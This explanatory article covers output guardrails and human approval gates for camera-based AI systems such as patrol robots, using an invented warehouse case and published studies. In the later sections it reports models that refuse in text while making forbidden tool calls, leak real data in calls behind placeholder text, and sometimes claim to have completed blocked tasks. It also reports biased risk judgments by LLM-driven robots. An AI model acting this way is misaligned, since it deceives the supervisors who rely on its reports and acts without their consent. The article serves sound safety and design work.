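# Rules on what an AI system says about people and human approval of what it does

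## From a camera image to a physical action

Some AI systems watch people through cameras, write about what those people are doing and propose physical responses. Security patrol robots are the clearest example. ASIS International, a professional association for the security industry, describes robots that patrol set routes with cameras, thermal sensors and motion detectors, and command centers where software assigns tasks to both robots and human guards. In its example of a suspicious package, the software sends a robot to investigate and notifies the staff at the same time, so the robot may already be moving when a person first learns of the package.

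Such a system needs two controls. An *output guardrail* is an automatic check that blocks, removes or rewrites text about people before anyone reads it. An *authorization gate* is the point in the workflow where an action toward a person stops until an *approver*, someone with the right to approve it, approves it. The path of one image from the camera to the motor shows why a system needs both.

### An invented patrol robot

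In this invented case, a patrol robot drives through a warehouse at night, and its camera records a person lying on the ground beside gate 4. The robot's software can write a report for the guard room and propose any of four actions: speak to the person, follow them if they get up and walk off, lock the gate, or call the police. The person could be a driver who has fallen or a worker asleep on a break, and one picture may not be enough to tell which. A shift supervisor in the guard room has the authority to approve any of the four actions.

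### From the image to the equipment

The information travels in this order: camera, vision-language model, description, proposal, checks, executor, equipment.

*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) defines a *vision-language model* as a function with learned parameters that takes images or video frames plus text, and whose outputs are often text, scores or structured predictions. One part of the model generates text, and another part lets that text draw on a numerical representation of the image. On the patrol robot, the text input would be a standing instruction such as "report people and hazards in this aisle".

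A *description* is anything the system writes or signals about a person it observes, from a full report to a bare alert such as "possible gun". A *proposal* is a structured request by the system to carry out one named action with stated details. It has no effect until someone authorizes it.

Programmers usually format a proposal as a *tool call*. OpenAI's guide for programmers, *Function calling*, describes a tool call as a response in which the model names one of the available functions and fills in the details. The application sends the model a request with a list of available tools, and the model returns a tool call. The application then runs its own code with those details, sends the result back, and receives a final answer or further calls. For the patrol robot, the call might name the function "lock gate" with the detail "gate 4". The gate has not moved at this point, because the call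 is only structured text and the application determines whether any code runs.

Aalto University's *Tools, Agents, and Workflow Automation*, a course page, describes the same division of labor, in which the application inspects and validates the request before executing the function. None of these steps involves a person. If the programmer adds no authorization gate, a well-formed request to lock gate 4 can go straight to the lock. OpenAI also offers a strict mode that makes calls follow the required format, but a correct format doesn't show that locking the gate is a good idea. The guide also advises programmers to expect several calls in one response. The patrol robot's model could therefore return a call to greet someone and a call to lock the gate together, and each proposal would need its own decision.

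Tool calls already move real equipment. In Armada AI's *SCOPE* (2026), a language model plans the movements of a security-type camera that can turn, tilt and zoom. It calls a fixed set of skills, one of which is a vision-language model. It has the same tools for a simulated camera as for a physical one. The best of 20 model pairings reached 73.8% accuracy on 541 tasks.

The last software component before the hardware is the *executor*, which alone can send commands to motors, locks, radios or other equipment. The vision-language model's output therefore follows two paths. The description goes through the output guardrail to a human reader. The proposal must pass the authorization gate and a *physical safety check* before it reaches the executor. The physical safety check automatically tests whether a motion is mechanically safe, regardless of who ordered it.

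A system can send its output only to a human reader. A robot-dog project on the developer blog of the software company Classmethod used a vision-language model to turn office images into a short form with a list of objects, a risk level of "medium" and the recommended action "operator confirmation". The software has no connection to the robot's movement or posture, so a bad recommendation could mislead a person but not move the robot.

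In *See Something, Say Something*, Oza, Shah and colleagues (2026) built an indoor patrol robot that is much closer to the invented warehouse robot. One model captions each camera image. A language model then uses the caption and a map of the image's most salient regions to name the hazard and score its risk from 0 to 10. Scores of 0 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. A medium or high score sets off an alarm, and the level also determines who receives the message. A person lying on the floor counts as high, so the robot speaks to people nearby and sends an emergency notification with the location. For a knife near a person in a public area, it also emails the authorities.

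The algorithm that Oza and colleagues publish goes from the risk level to a finished message to delivery without any human decision. The process took about 12 seconds on average, and if it takes longer than 20 seconds, a simple rule sends a prewritten alert based on the last known risk level. The researchers' reason is speed, since a late warning delays help in an emergency. That is a good reason when someone is unconscious on the floor, but a weaker one for emailing the authorities about a person with a knife, because a mistaken message may bring armed officers to someone who was opening boxes.

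### False alarms and missed cases

How often such mistakes occur depends on the system's *classifier*, a model that sorts what the camera records into categories such as "person in distress" and "no person in distress". Many classifiers compute a score between 0 and 1 and compare it with a threshold. According to Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, a human chooses this threshold; it is not learned in training. With a threshold of 0.8, a score of 0.9 triggers the alert and a score of 0.7 does not.

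The classifier can make two kinds of error. In a *false positive*, it reports something that is absent, as when the robot reports a collapsed person where a worker is resting. In a *false negative*, it misses something that is present, as when the robot drives past a driver who has had a heart attack. Google's *AI Outside In* prefers the names "false alarms" and "missed targets" because the technical terms confuse even many professionals. A lower threshold generally produces more false alarms and fewer missed targets, and a higher one does the reverse, so the choice of threshold affects which people bear the errors.

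A single accuracy figure can hide this. In Google's example, snow falls in a city on 25 days in a century, so a model that predicts "no snow" every day is 99.93% accurate but useless. People rarely lie beside warehouse gates, so a robot that never reported anyone lying there would also score well. Oza and colleagues report 80% detection accuracy over more than 60 runs in corridors and a kitchen, against 70% for a version that judged risk from the object alone. The 80% figure does not separate false alarms from missed targets, and the researchers call the comparison version intentionally simple.

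Even if the classifier is right that a person is lying beside gate 4, that does not determine what the robot may write about that person or do to them.

### Three questions about one event

The question *May this be said about this person?* concerns the content and wording of the description. "Person lying beside gate 4, no movement for two minutes, cause unknown" keeps to what the camera recorded, while "Drunk tramp sprawled at gate 4" adds a guess and an insult. The output guardrail handles this question with rules on what a description may contain.

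*Has someone entitled to do so authorized this action?* The answer depends on who has the right to lock gate 4 and whether that person has agreed to lock it tonight. Neither the image nor the wording of the report can establish this. The authorization gate enforces the requirement, and it must sit where the model cannot bypass it.

*Is the motion mechanically safe?* This is a matter of distances, speeds and forces. Barak Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, works through a warehouse robot that moves at 1.2 meters per second, takes 0.25 seconds to react and brakes at 1.6 meters per second squared. Its stopping distance is the distance covered while reacting, plus the distance covered while braking, plus a margin of 0.2 meters:

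1.2 × 0.25 + 1.2² ÷ (2 × 1.6) + 0.2 = 0.95 meters

If an obstructed view means the robot can rely on only 0.8 meters being clear, it must not proceed as planned. The calculation gives the same result whether the robot is approaching the person to help or following them without permission. Mahmoud (2025) makes the related point that robots that use vision to keep their distance detect where a person stands but cannot tell a passive observer from an active collaborator.

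The boundary of this third question is less clear than the arithmetic suggests. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and excessive force, from semantic safety, which depends on what things mean, such as not serving peanuts to someone with an allergy. It places the two on a spectrum, according to how much the judgment depends on context and how long the harm takes to appear. For example, the bolt on gate 4 might close without touching anyone but keep an ambulance crew out ten minutes later. A physical safety check that looks only at the bolt will pass this action, so the supervisor has to consider the delayed harm when deciding whether to approve the lock.

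Speech falls under two of the questions. When the robot greets the person through its loudspeaker, the output guardrail has to pass the words and the approver has to permit the act of speaking.

The table sets the first two questions against each other. In all four cells the motion is mechanically safe.

| | Authorized action | Unauthorized action |
|---|---|---|
| **Acceptable text** | The report reads "Person lying beside gate 4, cause unknown." The supervisor approves a greeting, and the robot asks whether the person needs help. | The report reads "Person lying beside gate 4, cause unknown." The robot locks the gate, and nobody has approved it. |
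| **Unacceptable text** | The report reads "Drunk tramp sprawled at gate 4." The supervisor approves a greeting, and the robot politely asks whether the person needs help. | The report reads "Drunk tramp sprawled at gate 4." The robot locks the gate, and nobody has approved it. |

A single verdict of "pass" or "fail" can work only for the two cells in which text and action are both fine or both wrong. If the report is fair but the lock is unapproved, a "pass" lets the gate lock without authority, while a "fail" deprives the guard room of an accurate and perhaps urgent report about a person on the ground. If the report is insulting but the supervisor has approved the greeting, a "pass" shows the insult to a reader and stores it in the warehouse's files, while a "fail" cancels the offer of help.

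Even if a single program examined both matters and returned two results, the system would still have two controls, and a person would still have to answer the question about authority.

### How research has divided the controls

A review by Or, the founder and chief executive of STATE16, covers eleven bodies of research on AI systems whose outputs move machines. It identifies three established families of control. Semantic guardrails evaluate language, intent and compliance with policy. Safety filters keep low-level commands within a set of states that engineers have modeled as safe. Runtime assurance monitors a controller while it operates and can switch to a trusted backup. Each family relies on assumptions that the others do not check. In the review's example, a robot receives the instruction "move to the target pallet". The semantic guardrail passes the instruction because it is harmless,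 and the motion controller accepts the command because it relies on an outdated map. Neither checks whether the map is still accurate, so the robot drives into an aisle that is no longer clear.

To close such gaps, Or lists seven functions for a guardrail between the model and the machine: semantic validity, state validity, physical feasibility, spatial and operational validity, temporal validity, fallback authority and auditability. At gate 4, the first four would check whether locking fits the robot's task, whether the camera's information is current, whether the lock can carry out the command, and whether site rules allow it at that hour. The other three would check whether the action stays safe over the following minutes, determine what should happen if a check fails, and check whether an investigator could later reconstruct the decision. The action goes ahead only if every required check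 passes. Otherwise the system modifies it, blocks it, switches to a fallback or escalates to a person.

"Authorization" in this review is an automatic verdict, not a supervisor's consent. Escalation to a person is only one possible outcome, and an operator's confirmation is one type of evidence for semantic validity. The review largely leaves human factors out of scope. A robot could satisfy all seven functions and lock the gate without anyone's approval, unless the site's own rules required it. All seven functions concern the action, so an insulting report about the person on the ground would break none of them.

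Other recent work divides safety differently. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, distinguish action safety (physical limits), decision safety (whether the behavior suits the context) and human-centered safety (whether people find the robot predictable and trustworthy). They propose a decision gate that screens plans and an action gate that filters motor commands. They argue for keeping the two separate because a physical filter cannot detect that handing over a knife is dangerous in a given context, while a model that reasons about meaning cannot enforce its conclusions fast enough to prevent a collision. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a review of robotic manipulation, likewise places safety methods from language models before the motion, as "semantic safety mechanisms". Sinha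 and colleagues come closest to a control on descriptions, with a "content safety" category that covers rude remarks, offensive gestures and acting out stereotypes.

These divisions support separate controls for meaning and for motion, but they are less useful for questions of human authority. Sinha and colleagues divide a working robot's guardrails into those that act autonomously and those that defer to a person, which they say happens when the robot detects a hazardous or unfamiliar situation. But in the warehouse, locking gate 4 needs the supervisor's consent even when the model's interpretation of the camera image is certain, because she has the authority to decide.

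## Rules for describing people

The supervisor decides what to do about the person beside gate 4 partly from the robot's report, and she may have only a few seconds to read it. The output guardrail has to keep the facts she needs and remove guesses that could mislead her.

### What a report may contain

A report may state visible facts, such as "person lying on left side beside gate 4". It may also include an interpretation if it is worded as uncertain, such as "dark red stain on left sleeve, possibly blood". When the image does not settle a question, the report should read "cannot tell". This is more useful than an empty field because the supervisor learns that the software checked for an injury, for example, but could not determine whether there was one.

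The guardrail should restrict unsupported claims about identity, intent, emotion, criminality, intoxication and *protected traits* (characteristics such as race, religion and disability, on which the law forbids discrimination). As a commentary in Observer points out, an intoxicated person lying on a sidewalk may look the same to a police robot as an assault victim, but the two need different responses. A guard who reads "drunk" may not get help for someone with a head injury.

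The report can also use evidence from outside the image. If the badge reader at gate 4 registered a card at 02:05, the report can give the card number and the time. A company jacket, however, does not establish that its wearer works there. Whether an act is a crime often depends on facts that a camera cannot record, such as permission. "Person cutting the padlock on gate 4" describes only the act, while "burglar" would be wrong if the person were a maintenance worker who had lost the key.

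There may be no reliable record of a person's emotion or intent against which to check a model's answer. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of visual reasoning, includes tasks in which models infer emotion, intent and belief from appearance and behavior. Human annotators wrote the reference answers, so the researchers treat the scores as agreement with the annotators, and they warn that such inferences can encode stereotypes. A high score would not justify a model describing a stranger as angry.

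Some accurate guesses don't belong in a report either. The supervisor doesn't need to know the occupation of someone who may need an ambulance, even if the AI system can guess it correctly. *The Pervasive Blind Spot* (2025) tested what models can infer from everyday personal videos and found that GPT-4o-mini identified people's occupations from a single frame with 76.86% accuracy, compared with 29.88% for human evaluators.

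### The report on gate 4, rewritten

Suppose the robot's model writes six sentences about the person at gate 4. The table corrects them one at a time.

| Original sentence | Problem | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| "Drunk tramp sprawled at gate 4." | "Drunk" guesses at a cause. "Tramp" is an insult and a guess about where the person lives. | "Person lying beside gate 4, no movement from 02:14 to 02:16, cause unknown." |
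| "He's the foreigner we threw out last week." | Nothing in the image establishes identity or nationality. | "Identity: cannot tell. Gray jacket, dark trousers." |
| "He is angry and only pretending to sleep." | The sentence claims an emotion and an intention. | "Face turned toward the wall, eyes not visible." |
| "He came here to steal from the trailers." | The camera recorded no theft. | "Door of trailer 7 open. No recording of who opened it." |
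| "He has been in a fight and is bleeding." | "Fight" guesses at a cause, and the stain may not be blood. | "Dark red stain on left sleeve, possibly blood." |
| "He is armed." | The object is on the ground and may be a tool. | "Metal object about 15 cm long near right hand, possibly a knife." |

The new version keeps everything a guard needs to know before approaching. The clothing helps the guard find the person if they leave, which "foreigner" would not. The open trailer door is also relevant, and the supervisor can decide for herself whether it suggests theft. "Possibly" applies only to the interpretation of the stain and the object, so their color, size and position are still stated without hedging.

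### How often models make unsupported claims

*FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) tested eight vision-language models on 1,505 cropped photographs of adult faces, with 69 questions about each photograph on hiring, law and health care. Some questions supplied the evidence for an answer, for instance that a job candidate had all the qualifications. Others asked about something a face cannot show, such as whether the person was a security threat, and the right answer was "Cannot tell". *FairLens* calls an answer *sound* if it follows the evidence in the question, or abstains when the image cannot support an answer.

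On the 38 multiple-choice questions, the best model, Ovis2.5, gave sound answers 93.8% of the time, and the weakest, Llama-3.2-Vision, did so 21.9% of the time. Llama-3.2-Vision assigned a role or status in 99% of the cases where it should have abstained. Across all eight models, soundness averaged 82.2% for hiring, 60.0% for legal questions and 56.5% for health care. A patrol robot mostly faces questions about threats and injuries, which are similar to the legal and health care questions.

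A model can treat demographic groups equally and still give people unsupported labels. Llama-3.2-Vision's rate of unsupported labels differed by only 0.7 percentage points between groups, because it labeled nearly everyone. Multiple-choice results are also a poor guide to bias in free text. A language model acting as judge flagged 12.2% of Ovis2.5's free-text answers as biased, against 1.8% for GPT-5.2-reasoning, although GPT-5.2-reasoning had the lower soundness score, at 77.1%. An operator therefore has to test the kind of text the robot will write. These percentages may not hold in a warehouse, where the camera also records posture and surroundings.

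Telling a model to abstain has uneven effects. *The Pervasive Blind Spot* instructed models to answer "unknown" when they lacked evidence. For occupation, the rate of "unknown" answers was 96.50% in the most cautious case but only 24.47% for qwen-vl-max with the full video. The same instruction on a patrol robot could produce nearly empty reports from one model and many guesses from another.

One possible reason is that a model can register missing evidence internally without expressing it in the answer. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) contains 1,404 matched pairs of physics videos in which a single change makes the outcome impossible to determine. To score well, a model must answer correctly when the outcome can be determined and abstain when it cannot. The best of 16 models scored 0.292, which the researchers call poor. Yet simple classifiers that read a model's internal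 activations could separate answerable from unanswerable cases with an AUROC of up to 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers conclude that a fix will probably have to act at the output stage. The output guardrail also acts at that stage, but results from videos of physical events don't establish how well it would handle descriptions of people.

### How a trait in the text can affect a robot's choice

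A description may go to the supervisor and also to a language model that chooses the robot's next proposal, and a personal trait in the text can change that choice. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, tested this with GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, using typed prompts without a camera or a robot. They inserted a trait, such as a nationality or a disability, into the instructions for a robot's task and calculated the probability that the model assigned to each permitted answer.

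In one task, the prompt described a security patrol officer who judges people as low, medium or high risk. Mistral 7B assigned "high" an average probability of about 0.4. The probability was at least 0.7 for Palestinian, Muslim and Middle Eastern people, and among the lowest for Japanese, British and European people. GPT-3.5 assigned "high" a probability near zero for almost everyone, but about 0.5 for Iraqis.

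The direction of the bias varied by task. In a rescue task, GPT-3.5 gave low priority to white and able-bodied people, among others. The bias also varied with the word used for a group. When an office's occupant was called a "gypsy", GPT-3.5 gave "dirty" a probability of at least 0.8, but not when the occupant was called "Romani", a word for the same group.

Both models are old, so these figures do not predict what a current robot would do. But they are a reason to apply the output guardrail both before a description reaches the planning model and before it reaches the guard room. If one model both processes the image and makes the proposal, deleting a word from the report does not change that model's input.

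### Methods for enforcing the rules

With *fixed fields*, the model fills in a form instead of writing free text. For the patrol robot, the posture field could permit "standing", "sitting", "lying" and "cannot tell", and the injury field could permit "none visible", "possible", "clear" and "cannot tell". If the form has no field for mood or character, the model cannot record that someone is "angry".

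*From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) uses this approach in an experimental system that describes video from British police officers' body-worn cameras. The system has a fixed list of 16 event types, such as handcuffing and Taser use, and identifies people only by role, such as "officer" or "member of the public". It labels an event "unmapped" if none of the types fit. This avoids a forced match, but the reader then learns little about the event.

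A badly designed form can lead a model to make the claims that the form should prevent. In *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models*, Desai, Roy and Chakraborty (2025) showed five small open models 420 cropped faces and had them choose each person's occupation from 32 labels. The list included "Criminal" but not "cannot tell", and the prompt told the models to choose despite the limited context. One model chose "Criminal" for a person in a turban and gave the turban as a reason.

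Asking for reasons reduced the number of "Criminal" answers from 8 to 5, but the reasons were unreliable. The same model associated smiling with "Engineer" for a man and "Homemaker" for a woman. A written reason is therefore not evidence for a claim.

*Linking each claim to an image and a time* lets the reader check it. For example, "dark red stain on left sleeve" could link to camera 2 at 02:15:08, with the sleeve outlined. The software can reject any claim without a link, such as "he came here to steal", which could not reasonably be linked to any image.

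Mustafa and Husain's system attaches a time interval to every event and every line of speech. They compared it with three others on 27 public recordings totaling 118 minutes. It scored best on five of six measures, but 13.6% of its events had no support in the recording, and it attributed 27.7% of utterances to the wrong speaker. The unsupported events had time intervals too, so having a time interval does not make a claim true. The recordings over-represent severe, high-profile incidents, and no police force has used the system, so these are not error rates from normal police work.

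A classifier or second model can do part of the checking. A text classifier can catch "he is angry" without the image, because the rule forbids that claim whatever the image shows. Checking whether the image shows a knife requires a second vision-language model, which needs both the image and the sentence and should be able to answer "supported", "unsupported" or "cannot tell".

Mustafa and Husain used an automated judge to decide whether the recording supported each event. They validated it against blinded human labels because language models acting as judges have systematic biases. They used the judge only for evaluation, so its speed and accuracy in a live guardrail are still unknown. A second model may also repeat the first one's mistake. In the study by Desai and colleagues, models from two families based their answers on a turban, although one chose "Criminal" and the other "Homemaker".

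When a check finds a bad claim, the guardrail can block the report, remove the sentence or rewrite it. Blocking is simple, but it withholds the good sentences too. Removal keeps them, but it can delete a fact along with the insult. If the software removes "Drunk tramp sprawled at gate 4", the report loses the fact that someone is lying on the ground. Rewriting can preserve that fact, but the rewriting model may introduce a new claim. The rewritten sentence should therefore go through the same check, with a limit on the number of attempts to prevent an endless loop.

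Urgent facts need a route that does not depend on the free text. The system can fill in a prewritten message from the fields for a person on the ground, lack of movement, possible blood, a possible weapon and fire. If the guardrail blocks the report on gate 4, the guard room still receives "Person on ground beside gate 4, no movement since 02:14. Open camera 2." The patrol robot built by Oza and colleagues already sends a prewritten alert when its models take too long, and a blocked report could trigger the same kind of message. The message will still be wrong if the vision model has mistaken a tarpaulin for a person.

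### What a filter stops and lets through

In an invented example, patrol robots at several warehouses write 10,000 reports, of which 200 (2%) contain an unsupported claim. The filter catches 180 of these (90%) and wrongly blocks 294 of the other 9,800 (3%).

| | Stopped | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unsupported claim** | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| **Acceptable report** | 294 | 9,506 | 9,800 |
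| **Total** | 474 | 9,526 | 10,000 |

The filter reduces bad reports from 1 in 50 of those that reach a reader to about 1 in 476. But only 180 of the 474 reports it stops (38%) are bad. Acceptable reports outnumber bad ones 49 to 1, so blocking even a small share of them by mistake produces more wrong blocks than correct ones.

If one acceptable report in 50 describes an injured person, about six of the 294 wrongly blocked reports will do so. The number could be higher, because words such as "blood" and "knife" may trigger the filter. The separate route for urgent facts would still alert the guard room to each of these people, provided the model had filled in the injury field correctly.

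The balance depends heavily on how often the model makes unsupported claims. At 13.6%, the rate that Mustafa and Husain found for events, the same filter would stop 1,224 bad reports and about 259 good ones, and let 136 bad ones through. About 83% of its blocks would be correct. When the rate is low and most blocks are mistakes, removing or rewriting sentences is easier to justify than blocking whole reports.

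### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(f) of the European Union's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) prohibits marketing, putting into service or using an AI system to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, unless the system is intended for medical or safety reasons.

Article 5(1)(g) prohibits *biometric categorization* that uses data about a person's body or behavior, such as facial features or gait, to infer their race, trade union membership, sex life, sexual orientation, or political, religious or philosophical views. The ban does not cover labeling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, or categorizing biometric data in law enforcement.

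The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the European Commission interprets these bans. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation. The guidelines count warehouses as workplaces. A system may observe that an employee is smiling but may not conclude that the employee is happy. The guidelines don't count pain, fatigue or sickness as emotions, but they do apply the ban to intentions, so inferring from a worker's posture that he is about to attack someone could be unlawful unless the safety exception applies.

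That exception covers protecting life and health but not preventing theft, so the warehouse could not use it to justify monitoring the night shift's moods to protect stock.

It is less clear how the ban on emotion recognition in workplaces applies to people who do not work there. Under the guidelines, a supermarket may use cameras to detect suspicious customers without breaching the ban if it does not track employees and has sufficient safeguards. A stadium system that recognizes aggressive behavior does not breach the ban either if it incidentally screens security staff. A patrol robot that looks for intruders might be allowed on similar grounds, but it often cannot distinguish intruders from workers. Outside workplaces and educational institutions, emotion recognition is a high-risk use under the Act, with extra duties, and other laws may still forbid it.

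The emotion ban covers using a system to infer emotions, so deleting "angry" from the report afterward may not be enough to comply. Never asking the model about emotion is safer, which is another reason to use fixed fields.

In other respects, the guardrail has to be stricter than Article 5. The list in point (g) leaves out disability and age. The European Commission also places clothing and accessories, such as scarves and crosses, outside biometric categorization. Yet a turban was enough to make one of the models tested by Desai and colleagues answer "Criminal". A clothing field could therefore allow colors and ordinary garments but exclude religious dress unless a guard needs it to find the person.

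Article 5(1)(d) prohibits using AI to assess a person's risk of committing an offense solely from profiling or personality traits. *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of police using AI to predict criminal behavior solely from features such as a person's face. AI systems may still support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked directly to a crime.

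The bans took effect on 2 February 2025 and became enforceable on 2 August 2025. About a year after they took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced enforcement action, so enforcement had done little to clarify the uncertain cases. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a law firm's summary of a later amendment, reports that two further prohibitions will apply from 2 December 2026, alongside the existing bans.

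### Weapons, injuries and missed crimes

Strict rules could hide the facts that matter most, and some researchers think surveillance models are already too cautious. *Chain-of-Anomaly Thoughts with Large Vision-Language Models* (Domingos, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) reports that such models favor normal explanations and often fail to detect crimes. The researchers added a "criminal bias" through a final step that looks for anomalies, which raised the F1 score for detecting anomalies in low-resolution footage by 11.8 percentage points. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases the system finds.

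This result supports using a more sensitive detector, but its reports don't need accusatory language. The detector can flag the scene at gate 4 at a low threshold while the report still reads "metal object near right hand, possibly a knife". A higher F1 score also doesn't show who the remaining false alarms are about. The findings of Azeem and colleagues are a reason to check the false alarms separately for different groups of people.

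The objection is stronger against badly written rules. A ban on every mention of disability would remove "wheelchair overturned two meters from the person", which a rescuer needs to know. A ban on guessing age would remove "possibly a child". The rules need exceptions for traits that affect the help a person needs, though the wording should still describe what is visible. A filter that blocks every report containing "knife" would have a similar problem, because it would block warnings as well as accusations.

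Too much caution is also a failure. If the system answers "cannot tell" when a knife is in full view, the guard walks up to the person without a warning. The paired design that Pramono and colleagues used for physics videos could test for this. One image would show the knife clearly, and a matching image would show an arm covering it. The system would pass only if it reported a possible knife for the first image and "cannot tell" for the second.

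The alert should also include the image, because people tend to accept a machine's label, and a supervisor who sees only the words "possible knife" has nothing to check them against.

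## Why checking the text does not control the action

Even if every sentence that reached the guard room were fair and accurate, the robot could still lock gate 4 without approval. The output guardrail checks text, but the lock responds to tool calls. The same model produces both, and its text can contradict its tool calls.

### A refusal that comes after the command

Suppose someone sends the patrol robot a message asking it to shut the person in, and the system has no authorization gate. Events could run in this order:

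1. The model returns a tool call, "lock gate", with the detail "gate 4".
2. The application runs the call and the bolt closes.
3. The application sends the result back to the model.
4. The model writes its final text: "I can't lock a gate on someone without the supervisor's approval."
5. The output guardrail finds no insult or unsupported claim in that sentence and passes it to the guard room.

This message is worse than none because the supervisor now believes the gate is open and may not send anyone to unlock it. Blocking the message wouldn't unlock the gate, because the bolt had already moved at step 2.

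In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) observed the same order of events in seven small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They gave each model 296 harmful requests, each with a web address, and a tool to fetch the page. In 33.6% of the cases where a model called the tool, it then refused in writing in the same turn. The share ranged from zero for Mistral-7B to 46.6% for Mistral-Nemo-12B.

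Checking actions doesn't replace checking text either. In the same study, Mistral-7B called the tool on only 7.8% of the harmful requests, but when it made no call, it still wrote a harmful answer 64.5% of the time. A check on calls alone would have ranked it the safest of the seven models, although its overall rate of harmful answers was the third highest.

### Refusals and forbidden calls in the same run

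Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, measured the mismatch in larger models, using data from February 2026. They call a run *tool-call safe* if the model attempts no forbidden call, and *text-safe* if its final text contains a refusal and none of the personal data they planted in the test. A *divergent* run is text-safe but not tool-call safe.

Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, played assistants in six domains: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. Most requests were adversarial attempts to obtain protected information, and the rest were legitimate. The system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions to the model, had three versions. One was neutral, one told the model to verify that an action was authorized, and one encouraged it to use its tools. The tests produced 17,420 data points.

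Even with the safety-reinforced prompt, about 5% of the adversarial runs (219) were divergent, including some from each of the six models. The model made one forbidden call in 167 of these runs and two in the other 52.

For someone who relies on written refusals, the more useful figure is how often a model made a forbidden call despite refusing in its text. GPT-5.2 with the tool-encouraging prompt did this in 211 of 266 text-safe runs, or 79.3%. Claude with the safety-reinforced prompt did it in 1.0%. A reader could not tell from the wording of a refusal whether the model had also made the forbidden call.

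With the neutral prompt, Claude made no tool call in 74% of runs, so its low rate doesn't show that it chose its calls well. In runs with at least one call, each model was tool-call safe only 11% to 24% of the time. A patrol robot can't be safe just by avoiding its tools, because it needs them to do its job.

Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge that some divergent runs may be less serious than they look. A model may have fetched protected data and then declined to reveal it, which would at least have kept the data out of the answer. But if a model has already locked a gate, a refusal in its answer does not reopen it.

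GPT-5.2 sometimes replaced personal data with placeholders in its text but put the real values in its tool call. An output guardrail would find nothing to remove from that text.

The researchers also tested enforcement, in which fixed rules outside the model block forbidden calls. Enforcement reduced leaks of personal data in all six models, by 6 to 31 percentage points with the neutral prompt. It did not detectably reduce attempts, partly because a model learned of the rules only when they blocked a call, and by then the attempt had already been counted. The study could also have missed an effect smaller than about 10 points.

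Blocking a call also doesn't guarantee an honest report. In preliminary observations, some models tried other tools after a denial and, in extreme cases, reported that they had completed a blocked task. The guards should therefore use a sensor on the bolt, not the model's report, to check whether gate 4 is locked.

### The same request in chat and with tools

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that refuses harmful requests in chat will also refuse them on a robot, as a developer might conclude from chat tests. The study used 2,304 prompts in matched sets of three, which presented the same request as plain chat, with tools available, and with tools plus added pressure. The researchers counted how often harmful requests that a model had refused in chat led to an unsafe call in the matching version with tools. Twenty fixed rules determined which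 calls were unsafe.

The table gives the results for five open models without the added pressure.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls on those refused requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3% | 13.2% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% |

How often a model refused in chat did not reliably predict how it behaved with tools. Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen3-14B's rate of unsafe calls was more than twice as high. Command R 7B called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, which makes it look safest, but every one of those calls was unsafe.

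A safety-reinforced system prompt helped all five models, but unevenly. Compared with a neutral prompt, it cut Gemma's rate from 25% to 3% and Qwen's from 63% to 39%. The versions with tools also named specific tools, so the study cannot separate the effect of the tools from the effect of the wording.

### The refusal signal inside the model

Gupta and colleagues then looked for a cause in the models' *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a prompt. They averaged the activations separately for harmful and benign prompts, and took the difference between the two averages as a "refusal direction". A prompt's refusal signal is a single number that measures how far its activations point in that direction.

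The signal was weaker with tools than in chat in every model except Llama. In all five models, a weaker signal predicted an unsafe tool call, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.86 (0.5 is chance), so the signal could serve as a warning.

The signal worked less well as a control. Restoring it to its chat level removed only 13% to 34% of unsafe calls in four of the models, but 90% in Gemma. In most of these cases the model made no call at all, and 80% to 96% of the calls that the models still made were unsafe. A stronger signal removed nearly all unsafe calls only at levels that also suppressed legitimate tool use or made the output incoherent. A patrol robot, for example, could lose the call that summons help along with the one that locks the gate.

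The signal mainly affected whether a model acted, not how safely it acted. It may not be a pure refusal signal, since removing it made Qwen and Gemma refuse more often in chat.

### From software tools to robot arms

These three studies show that a model's text and its calls can disagree, and that how much they disagree depends on the model and its instructions. They do not predict how often a patrol robot would lock a gate after refusing to. Cartagena and Teixeira used mock software tools, Nawal and colleagues used a tool that could only read stored pages, and Gupta and colleagues did not execute the calls. Many of the requests were adversarial, while most instructions in a warehouse are ordinary. The models were small or now have successors.

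*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) later tested seven newer models on five unsafe tasks for robot arms, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of the text requests, but they refused in only 19% of the trials where they controlled a simulated robot from camera images. Six of the models then controlled a physical robot in the same way and refused in 18% of 612 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every text request but never refused when controlling the physical robot.

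Some of these failures were perception errors, such as two models describing a doll as a bag. But when the researchers told the models what the objects were, the models still refused only 18% of the time in simulation. Each task had a single wording, so the exact rates may not hold for other instructions.

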